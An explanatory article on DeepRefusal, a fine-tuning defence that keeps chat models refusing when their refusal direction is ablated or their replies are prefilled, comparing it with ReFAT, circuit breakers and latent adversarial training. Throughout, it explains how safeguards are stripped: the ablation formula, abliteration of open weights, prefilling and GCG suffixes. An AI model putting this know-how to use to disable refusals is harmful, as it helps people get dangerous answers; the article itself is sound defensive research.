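# DeepRefusal: training a language model to refuse when its refusal direction is removed

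## The refusal direction and why removing it disables refusal

DeepRefusal is a method of fine-tuning (further training) a chat model so that it keeps refusing harmful requests after someone has tampered with the internal signal behind its refusals. Five researchers at the Institute of Information Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced it in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2025). The paper came out in September 2025 and appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference.

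Developers teach chat models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals, and by rewarding them for refusing. This changes how the model tends to respond to harmful requests but does not reliably remove the knowledge needed to answer them, so anyone who can suppress the refusal may get the answer. Xie and colleagues target two weaknesses: refusal depends on a signal inside the model that an attacker can delete, and on the opening words of the answer, which an attacker can write in advance. Their work does not cover harmful fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on harmful examples. Both weaknesses were known before DeepRefusal, chiefly from two papers published in June 2024.

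### A direction that produces refusals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers at each token position, usually several thousand long, called the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token and passes through the model's layers, often a few dozen. Each layer adds to it twice, first through an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, then through a small neural network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

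A list of several thousand numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that a concept is more strongly present the further the arrow reaches along its direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this kind behind refusal. They ran chat models on a few hundred harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the end of the instruction, when the model has read the whole request and has not yet begun to answer. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

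r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts, such as topic and phrasing, and leaves the differences between the two groups. Subtracting one average from the other gives a different vector at each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

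A difference between averages is only a correlation, though, and harmful and harmless prompts might differ in many ways unrelated to the decision to refuse. To test whether the direction causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues added r to the activations on 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally answered such requests began to refuse them. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. When they removed the direction and gave the models 100 harmful instructions, the models refused less often and produced unsafe answers. The pattern held in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

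The evidence that this direction controls refusal is therefore strong for those models, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for its effect, and they allow that it may represent something like "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a direction computed from English prompts also switches off refusal in other languages, in tests that covered 14 languages. The research survey in *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments showing that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round a model's safeguards, can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal may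 also have their own directions. The basic method remains in use, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same subtraction and the same two interventions to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Directional ablation

The removal step has a simple formula. Scale r so that its length is 1, and let h be the activation at some layer and token position. Directional ablation replaces h with

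h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of h along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that part.

A two-dimensional example shows how the removal works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let h = (5, 0). Then r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The part of h along r is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and subtracting it leaves h' = (3.2, −2.4). This vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The component at right angles to r, along (0.8, −0.6), is still 4.

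In a real model the subtraction removes one dimension out of several thousand. This helps to explain how a model can lose its refusals and still write fluent, informed answers. Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and every token position, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the stream. (DeepRefusal uses the same subtraction in training, at places chosen at random.)

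Some jailbreaks seem to suppress the refusal direction through the prompt alone. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense found by a search algorithm, which makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. They added the suffix to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model from Alibaba. The activations' alignment with the refusal direction dropped to roughly the level of harmless requests, whereas a random suffix of the same length left it high. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one suffix on one small model. But Xie and colleagues also observed a marked decline in this alignment on jailbreak prompts, and they concluded that deleting the direction could stand in for jailbreaks in general.

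### Abliteration and open weights

Directional ablation in this form requires an intervention every time the model runs. Abliteration makes the change permanent by editing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that no layer can write along the refusal direction. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, explains that the name joins "ablation" and "obliteration". Arditi and colleagues showed that the edit is mathematically equivalent to ablating the direction at every step. The edit needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

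They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Qwen 7B complied with 79% of them, up from 7% before the edit. Meta's Llama-2 7B complied with only 23% when run with its default system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation), but with 80% without it. The higher figure is more relevant for a downloaded model, because whoever runs the model decides whether to include the system prompt. In separate tests, *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) found that abliteration lowered the refusal rates of undefended models by 70 to 80 percentage points.

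The edit reduces general ability only slightly, at least on the tests that Arditi and colleagues ran. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 before the edit and 79.8 after it on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and went from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell consistently, by 2.3 points for the same model. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, abliteration is less certain to work on the largest current models and can measurably degrade their performance.

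This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can filter requests, limit their rate, monitor use and withdraw access. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that someone who has downloaded the weights faces none of these controls and can work on the model offline for as long as they like. The developer also cannot take back a release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of the resulting risks as irreversible.

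Models with their safeguards deliberately removed, by abliteration or other means, are already common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Many of the copies are on other people's accounts, where they remain available if the original disappears.

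### Refusal in the first few words

The other weakness is what Qi, Panda and colleagues called shallow safety alignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024, later published at ICLR 2025), they argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

Refusals are formulaic at the start. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such openings on the base version of the same model, which had received no safety training. On its own, it gave harmful responses in 68.6% of cases. When they began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", it did so in only 2.1%, because a text that opens with an apology and a refusal usually continues as a refusal. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to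 begin its replies. Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that their predictions differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People write example refusals that decline from the first word, never ones that start a harmful answer and then break off. Training by reward has a similar gap because it scores replies that the model itself generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

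A little probability shows what goes wrong. The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of its first token multiplied by the chance of the rest, given that first token:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

In the extreme case, training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model passes its safety tests. But if someone else supplies the first token, only the second factor matters, and the model is certain to give the harmful answer.

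In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of a compliant answer, and the model continues from there. Llama-2 7B Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

Prefilling also has legitimate uses. Anthropic recommended it in its documentation, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, as a way to keep a reply in a format such as JSON. Qi and colleagues noted that this feature could be open to the same exploit. Anthropic ended support for prefilling with Claude 4.6, according to release notes from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model cannot block prefilling this way, because the person running the model controls how each answer begins.

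Newer open-weight models are still vulnerable to prefill attacks. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that prefilling 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested more than 20 prefilling strategies in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* and concluded that such attacks work consistently against all major current open-weight models. Some reasoning models resisted generic openings better, but openings tailored to the particular model still worked.

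### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers usually score a defence by its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer. An attack that gets harmful answers to 10 of 500 requests has an ASR of 2%. A lower ASR means a stronger defence, but the figure depends on how the replies are judged. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is quick, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the reply is harmful or coherent, so many studies use another language model to read each reply. But Brugere and colleagues point out that harm classifiers count evasive, off-topic and garbled replies as safe, so a damaged model can have a low ASR without refusing any requests.

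A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so tests of a defence also need to report over-refusal, the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. These tests usually use harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. When measuring over-refusal, Xie and colleagues also count gibberish and replies that decline and then change the subject as refusals.

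## How DeepRefusal trains a model to rebuild refusal

Developers often harden a model against jailbreaks through adversarial training, in which they attack the model and train it to refuse the prompts that worked. Finding a single working prompt can take thousands of runs of the model. To avoid collecting jailbreak prompts, Xie and colleagues ablate the refusal direction during training. If jailbreaks succeed by weakening that direction, ablating it should imitate many attacks at once, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

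### Do jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction?

Xie and colleagues support this premise with the drop in alignment on jailbreak prompts mentioned earlier. They measured alignment at the last token of each prompt by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The drop is only a correlation, and an earlier paper provides better evidence.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. GCG searches for a nonsense suffix of the kind described above. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the fourth attack uses human-written templates. For the prompts that worked, Yu and colleagues measured how each attack shifted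 the model's activations. Except in the earliest layers, the average shift was much closer to the opposite of the refusal direction than chance would explain.

They then reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the activations' component along the refusal direction at its average level for plain harmful requests. All four attacks largely stopped working. This didn't noticeably damage the models. Llama 3 8B scored 65.5 on the MMLU knowledge exam with the component held fixed, against 65.9 normally.

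This evidence is good but not conclusive. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring it might also block a jailbreak that worked in some other way. The measured shifts make that explanation less likely. Coalson and Hong later found the same pattern with six attacks, which reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction by up to 83% (*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, 2026).

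Yu and colleagues also argued that ablating the refusal direction is close to the most damaging change an attacker could make to the activations. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that directions from the last few layers did nearly the most damage. But random vectors are a weak test in a space of several thousand dimensions, and an attacker who searched for a damaging direction might find one that does more harm.

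A more recent finding complicates the premise. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a prompt refusal takes shape. They ran a small Qwen model on "How to make a bomb?", saved its activations, and copied them a few layers at a time into a run on "How to make a cake?". If the model then refused to discuss cake, the copied activations were enough to cause refusal. Across 40 such pairs of prompts, the effect was strong at the harmful word and at the tokens just after it, where it peaked in the middle layers. It then faded, and in the bomb example it recovered only partly at the last token. Xie and colleagues took their measurements at that last token.

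Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so a suffix after the request cannot change the activations at the request's tokens. Hu and colleagues built a detector to pick up the signal at these earlier tokens and trained it without examples of the attacks they later tested. It flagged between 85.4% and 96.5% of GCG prompts on three models, at a setting that also flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. They caution that an encoded request, such as Base64 text that the model fails to decode, may never produce the signal.

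This is mostly encouraging for DeepRefusal, because the model's early signal about the request remains under a suffix attack, leaving something from which to rebuild a refusal. But it also means that ablation only roughly imitates a jailbreak, since a suffix weakens refusal late in the prompt, whereas ablation can remove the direction at any token. The early signal may not lie along the refusal direction, because the detector works on the raw activations.

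### Choosing the direction and ablating it at random

Training has two stages. In the first, Xie and colleagues choose a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, keeping the candidate that best triggers refusal when added and disables it when ablated. They use this single direction for all layers and keep it fixed.

They also tried recomputing the direction during training, but the result was unstable and often failed to do both. Keeping the direction fixed also has a drawback, because fine-tuning changes the model and a different direction may control refusal by the end.

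The second stage is fine-tuning with probabilistic activation ablation (PAA). For each batch of examples, the training program draws a number Q for every layer and a number M for every combination of layer and token. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The activation h at that layer and token becomes

h' = h − Q × M × r(r·h)

When Q and M are both 1, this is the directional ablation described earlier. When either is 0, h stays as it was.

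Xie and colleagues chose p = 0.5, which gave the best balance between protection and over-refusal in their tests. The chance of ablation at a given layer and token is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so PAA ablates about 8 of them at any one token. PAA skips a whole layer when Q is 0, so on average it leaves 16 layers untouched and ablates about half the tokens in the other 16.

The program makes these draws separately for three sets of activations in each layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP, a small neural network), and the residual stream. The 8-layer figure applies to each set. The chance that PAA ablates at least one of the three at a given layer and token is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

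Ablating the residual stream at a token removes whatever earlier layers have written there along the refusal direction. Later layers can write it again, but the next ablation removes that too. With about 8 ablations spread over 32 layers, the model has on average only a few layers between ablations to rebuild it. The model can also use attention to fetch information from tokens where the direction wasn't removed. To refuse under these conditions, it can't depend on any one layer or token.

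The model almost never trains with the direction removed at every layer. The chance that PAA ablates the residual stream at all 32 layers for a given token is 0.25³², which is effectively zero. Abliteration permanently removes the direction at every layer, so any protection against it depends on the model generalizing from partial ablations to a complete one.

### The loss and the training data

PAA changes the model's activations during training, while the training examples determine how the model learns to respond. DeepRefusal combines PAA with harmful-prefix augmentation, which Qi and colleagues introduced to counter prefilling attacks. Each augmented example contains a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, and the model is trained to continue with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 256 such examples along with ordinary harmless ones, the success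 rate of a five-token prefilling attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%.

Xie and colleagues minimize this loss, with PAA active throughout:

loss = 0.2 × [−log P(refusal | harmful request + first k tokens of a harmful answer)] + 0.8 × [−log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

The negative logarithm penalizes the model for giving the desired text a low probability. The penalty is about 0.1 when the model gives the desired next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Qi and colleagues also used the weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which put most of the emphasis on keeping the model useful. The prefix length k is a random number from 20 to 25. The paper doesn't explain this range, but it cites a finding that refusals typically begin within the first 20 tokens of a reply.

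The formula doesn't quite match the text around it, which lists three kinds of training pair:

- a harmless request with a helpful answer
- a harmful request with a refusal
- a harmful request with the start of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal

The formula leaves out plain harmful requests paired with refusals. Qi and colleagues covered them by setting k to 0 half the time, but here k is never below 20. The omission may be only a matter of notation, because the step-by-step algorithm samples all three kinds.

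The formula also applies ablation to the harmless examples, and Xie and colleagues don't explain why. It could be deliberate, since it would teach the model to keep answering ordinary questions when part of the direction is missing. They printed the same formula in the conference version, so anyone reproducing the method should check the loss against their released code.

The small training set has 2,000 harmful requests from the data for CircuitBreaker, an earlier defence, and 4,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. It also has 500 borderline examples from XSTest and a similar test, OR-Bench, which are meant to limit over-refusal.

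Xie and colleagues train a LoRA adapter rather than the whole model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 correction to it needs one 4,096 by 16 matrix and one 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Developers can add the correction to the original weights after training, so the finished model is no larger than the original.

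One pass through the data, in batches of 16, takes roughly 400 updates. This took about 45 minutes on a single Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, so almost any developer of an open-weight model could afford to try it. In April 2026 Xie and colleagues released a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DeepRefusal.

### How ReFAT differs

DeepRefusal's closest predecessor is ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), which Yu and colleagues proposed in the paper with the restoration experiment. Both methods rest on the same premise and train a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing, but they differ in most details.

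| | DeepRefusal | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One for all layers, fixed before training | One per layer, recomputed every four steps |
| Place of ablation | Random layers and tokens | The last three quarters of the layers |
| Frequency | A quarter of layer-token positions, at p = 0.5 | Half of the training steps, at random |
| Examples under ablation | Harmful and, in the printed loss, harmless | Harmful only |
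| Harmful prefixes | 20 to 25 tokens | None |
| Training data | 2,000 harmful, 4,000 harmless, 500 borderline | 5,000 harmful, 5,000 harmless, 150 borderline |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 128 (64 for Gemma 7B) |

Yu and colleagues recompute the directions during fine-tuning because the model's activations keep changing. Each time, they use 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Recomputing adds about 50% to the number of forward passes (runs of the model without the weight update) in ordinary fine-tuning. By their count, R2D2, an established form of adversarial training, needs 2,566 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning.

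ReFAT ablates the refusal direction only on harmful requests, which could teach a model to treat the missing direction itself as a sign that it should refuse. If DeepRefusal's loss is as printed, it prevents this shortcut because the direction is also ablated on harmless requests. However, Yu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, even harmless requests produce activations that are not near zero along the refusal direction. Setting that component to zero can therefore push activations outside their normal range, and DeepRefusal does this to harmless examples too.

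ReFAT gave substantial protection in its authors' tests. When they ablated the refusal direction, the original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests and the ReFAT version to 10.4%. ReFAT lowered the rate from 85.6% to 21.1% for Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% for Gemma 7B. Refusal training on the same data without ablation left Llama 3 8B at 50.8%, so nearly all of that model's improvement came from ablating the direction during training. On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT also lowered the success rate of GCG from 27.1% to 13.3% and of PAIR from 29.9% to 11.5%.

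Some of the GCG prompts that still worked made the model answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless requests used to compute their directions were too uniform, and they recommend a more varied set. A direction computed from a narrow sample may miss part of what makes a model refuse. DeepRefusal computes its direction only once, so it could have the same problem.

### What the model may be learning

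Xie and colleagues say the trained model rebuilds its refusal mechanism. This could mean that the model learns to restore the refusal direction, either by writing it back into the residual stream after each ablation or by copying it from tokens where it survived. It could also mean that the model learns to represent refusal in some other form, along different directions or through a process that no single direction captures.

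The difference matters for open-weight models. A model can restore the refusal direction when ablation is only partial, as it is in training, but abliteration prevents every layer from writing along that direction. A model that represents refusal in another way could still refuse after abliteration. An attacker might then search the defended model for whatever it now relies on and remove that too.

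Yu and colleagues published a few replies that show what recovery can look like. Under ablation, the original Llama 3 8B answered a request for help with identity theft with "A sneaky question!" and began to list the steps. The ReFAT version also began playfully, but then refused. Ablation evidently changed how the reply began without preventing the refusal, but either explanation could account for that.

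Coalson and Hong believe that ReFAT and DeepRefusal both harden the refusal mechanism a model already has, rather than adding independent ones. In each round of their own method, they find a direction that currently controls refusal, ablate it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. After ten rounds with Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions at once raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%.

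For comparison, they trained another copy while ablating only the newest direction in each round. This copy also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but when they ablated all ten together, attacks succeeded 97% of the time. Their explanation is that the model could keep relying on earlier directions, so it never had to learn an independent way to refuse.

DeepRefusal also ablates only one direction, so its models might have a similar weakness. The comparison is loose, because DeepRefusal keeps the same direction throughout and ablates it in random places. Coalson and Hong did not trace the refusal directions inside a DeepRefusal model, and Xie and colleagues do not establish which kind of rebuilding occurs in theirs.

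## What the authors' tests show, and what the protection costs

Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal on four open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They took 500 harmful requests from three public test sets (AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench) and tried them on each model, both without an attack and under six attacks. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the paper has no results for larger ones.

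Four of the attacks are GCG, human-written jailbreak templates, prefilling, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task. The other two ablate the refusal direction while the model runs, one using the direction from the original model and the other using the direction from the defended model.

DeepRefusal trains the model on ablation and harmful prefixes, so the ablation and prefilling tests closely resemble its training. The model isn't trained on GCG, the templates or CodeAttack, so these attacks are a better test of whether ablation can stand in for jailbreaks in general.

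GCG is slow to run, and Xie and colleagues report using it on only 100 requests. Every GCG success rate in their main results is an even percentage, which would be unlikely with 100 requests but expected with 50, since each request would then count for two percentage points.

Xie and colleagues also don't name the judge they used to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Their code repository refers users to the code of an earlier defence, circuit breakers, whose developers used HarmBench's classifier. If Xie and colleagues used it too, garbled replies to harmful requests would count as safe.

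### Results by model and attack

Each cell gives the attack success rate for the original model, then for the DeepRefusal version, in percent.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 7.0 → 0.0 | 7.6 → 0.0 | 82.8 → 1.5 | 10.6 → 0.0 |
| CodeAttack | 87.1 → 0.2 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 89.6 → 0.0 |
| GCG | 24.0 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 6.0 | 82.0 → 8.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
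| Ablation, original model's direction | 92.5 → 0.4 | 90.4 → 0.0 | 94.8 → 0.0 | 78.9 → 1.3 |
| Ablation, defended model's direction | 92.5 → 0.2 | 90.4 → 36.9 | not reported | 78.9 → 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 86.8 → 0.4 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 95.8 → 0.2 | 17.5 → 0.0 |

DeepRefusal stops nearly all attacks on Llama 3 and Gemma, but CodeAttack still succeeds on Mistral 73.5% of the time. Ordinary refusal training on the same data leaves the rate at 77.5%, so ablation during training adds almost nothing here. Circuit breakers reduce the rate to 15.4%. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this result. CodeAttack may work on Mistral without weakening the refusal direction, or the direction itself may be poor, because the original Mistral answered 36.7% of the harmful requests without any attack. For the Mistral ablation tests, Xie and colleagues took the direction from a copy that had first gone through refusal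 training, and they give no result for a direction computed on the defended model.

That gap matters because attacks on the defended Llama 2 succeeded 0.0% of the time when the attacker removed the original model's direction, but 36.9% of the time when the attacker computed a new direction on the defended model. Refusal in that model seems to have moved partly to a different direction, which the same subtraction of averages can find. Anyone who downloads a model can compute a new direction, so 36.9% is the relevant figure.

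Xie and colleagues report an overall reduction in attack success of approximately 95% but don't explain how they averaged. The attack success rates in the 23 filled cells of the results table add up to 1,454.8 before DeepRefusal training and 130.6 after, a fall of 91.0%. Averaging the percentage fall in each cell gives 92.8%. The figure from the totals reaches 95.8% only if Mistral's CodeAttack result is left out. The difference between 91% and 95% is small, but the reduction varies widely between models, from 99.6% for Gemma and 99.2% for Llama 3 to 85.8% for Llama 2 and 81.2% for Mistral.

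### The rival defences

Xie and colleagues compared DeepRefusal with ordinary refusal training, with refusal training plus harmful-prefix augmentation, and with three defences by other groups. They ran only one of those three, circuit breakers, on all four models.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, set out to interrupt harmful answers rather than to strengthen refusal. They train a model on harmful text until its activations at two chosen layers are at right angles to those of the original model on the same text. The rerouting part of the loss is

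loss = max(0, cosine similarity of new and original activations)

This term reaches zero once the two are at right angles. Another term keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones. When the trained model starts on a harmful answer, its activations diverge from the original model's, and it may produce nonsense instead of a refusal. In Zou and colleagues' own tests on Llama 3 8B, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and that of GCG attacks fell from 44.5% to 2.5%.

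Latent adversarial training is closer to DeepRefusal, since it also disturbs the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) search for a new disturbance for each request, choosing the one that pushes the model hardest towards a harmful answer, whereas DeepRefusal always removes the same direction. On Llama 3 8B, combining this with a similar method that disturbs the input cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 6.8% and of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 0.9%. Training took nine times as much computation as refusal training.

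In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, latent adversarial training stopped all prefilling attacks and held GCG's success rate to 2.0%, but ablation still worked 91.0% of the time, hardly less than on the original model. Using a different judge and different requests, Yu and colleagues had found that the training lowered ablation's success rate only from 53.3% to 45.0%. Ablation probably still works because Sheshadri and colleagues' training disturbs only four layers, only at the tokens of the prompt, and by a limited amount, whereas ablation acts at every layer and on every token, including those of the answer.

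How well circuit breakers withstand ablation depends on which refusal direction is removed. On Llama 3, removing the defended model's own direction produced harmful answers only 1.2% of the time, but removing the original model's direction did so 48.0% of the time. On Llama 2, the defended model's direction was the more effective one, at 66.0% compared with 7.9% for the original's. An attacker can try both, so the higher figure is the fair one. By that measure, ablation succeeds against circuit breakers 48.0% of the time on Llama 3, 66.0% on Llama 2 and 39.5% on Gemma, compared with 0.4%, 36.9% and 1.3% against DeepRefusal. This is the best evidence in the paper that DeepRefusal adds something the earlier defences lacked.

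Ablation contributes little to some of the other gains. Refusal training alone reduced CodeAttack's success rate on Llama 2 from 49.0% to 0.4%, and training with harmful prefixes alone reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks to 3.0% or less on every model.

### Other directions, languages and random seeds

A defence could do well in these tests by resisting only directions computed as a difference of averages. Xie and colleagues therefore also attacked Llama 3 with directions built in three other ways. One method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and uses the direction at right angles to its boundary. This attack succeeded 66.9% of the time on the original model and 1.3% on the defended one. The other two methods come from work that treats refusal as several directions. Their attacks succeeded 90.6% and 46.8% of the time on the original model and never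 on the defended one. These are strong results, but Xie and colleagues report them only for Llama 3, where the basic attack already failed. Tests on Llama 2 would have been more informative because the basic attack partly worked there.

They also tested the models on 440 harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, without training in any of these languages. The defended Llama 3 answered at most 0.7% of them, down from between 20% and 29%. Mistral's rate on the French requests fell from 57.3% to 4.6%. The highest rate for any defended model was 5.9%, for Mistral in Marathi and Malayalam. This partly answers the worry that a direction computed from a narrow sample of prompts would miss other kinds of language. But these were translated requests with no ablation or adversarial suffix, whereas the Italian failures that Yu and colleagues found came from GCG.

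GCG starts its search from a random point, so Xie and colleagues repeated it on Llama 3 with three random seeds. DeepRefusal averaged 3.0% with a spread of 3.0, against 1.0% for circuit breakers and 2.0% for latent adversarial training. The three are too close to rank. The spread of 4.0 reported for latent adversarial training also can't be a standard deviation, as Xie and colleagues describe it, because three percentages averaging 2.0 can have a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 (when two are 0 and one is 6).

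Refusal training did far worse, at 62.0%, well above the original Llama 3's 24.0%. Xie and colleagues don't explain why extra refusal training would make a model so much easier to attack. When Yu and colleagues added refusal training, the figure barely changed, from 27.1% to 28.3%. Part of DeepRefusal's large lead over refusal training may therefore come from an unusually weak baseline.

Xie and colleagues vary the random seed only in the attack, and don't report how much results vary when they train the same model again. Brugere and colleagues surveyed defences against abliteration and found that earlier papers had repeated either the attack or the training, but never both. Sheshadri and colleagues did train with three seeds, and they give the standard error for each result.

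### Which parts of the method matter

Xie and colleagues removed or changed parts of DeepRefusal one at a time, again on Llama 3, to see what each contributes. Without harmful-prefix augmentation, prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time, almost as often as on the original model, but ablation still failed completely. When training included the prefixes but not ablation, prefilling succeeded 3.0% of the time and ablation 77.7%. Each of these two parts therefore protects against the attack it imitates but does little against the other.

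GCG succeeded 50.0% of the time with either part of the training alone and 2.0% with both. It searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with a chosen compliant opening, so a successful suffix may both weaken the refusal direction and act like a prefill. If so, a model would need both kinds of training to resist it.

Training with a separate direction for each layer raised the success rate of ablation from 0.2% to 77.4%, and recomputing the direction during training raised it to 75.8%. Xie and colleagues conclude that a single fixed direction works best. The test may account for part of the layer-wise version's worse result, because the attack removes one direction from all layers, as the standard version does in training.

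The recomputed version also failed against prefilling, which succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% against the layer-wise version. This is strange because changing the direction shouldn't affect what the model learns from harmful prefixes. Xie and colleagues don't explain the result, but it is close enough to the 83.7% for training without prefixes to suggest that the prefixes were missing or had no effect in that run.

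This does not settle how DeepRefusal compares with ReFAT. Xie and colleagues did not run ReFAT itself. They tested a variant that borrows its recomputing step but differs in many other ways, so 75.8% is not a score for ReFAT. The 10.4% that Yu and colleagues measured for ReFAT also can't be compared with DeepRefusal's 0.2%, because the same original model scored 53.3% in one paper and 92.5% in the other.

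Xie and colleagues also varied p, the probability that controls how often training ablates the refusal direction. In the table below, the second column is p², the share of layer-token positions ablated, and the remaining columns show their results for Llama 3, in percent.

| p | Positions ablated | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, defended model's direction | GCG | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
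| 0 | 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, Llama 3 mostly keeps refusing when its original refusal direction is removed, but removing a direction computed on the defended model still disables refusal 73.5% of the time. That rate drops sharply between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Llama 2 at p = 0.5 shows a milder form of the same pattern, with rates of 0.0% for the original direction and 36.9% for the recomputed one. A higher p might have protected Llama 2 better, but Xie and colleagues varied p only on Llama 3.

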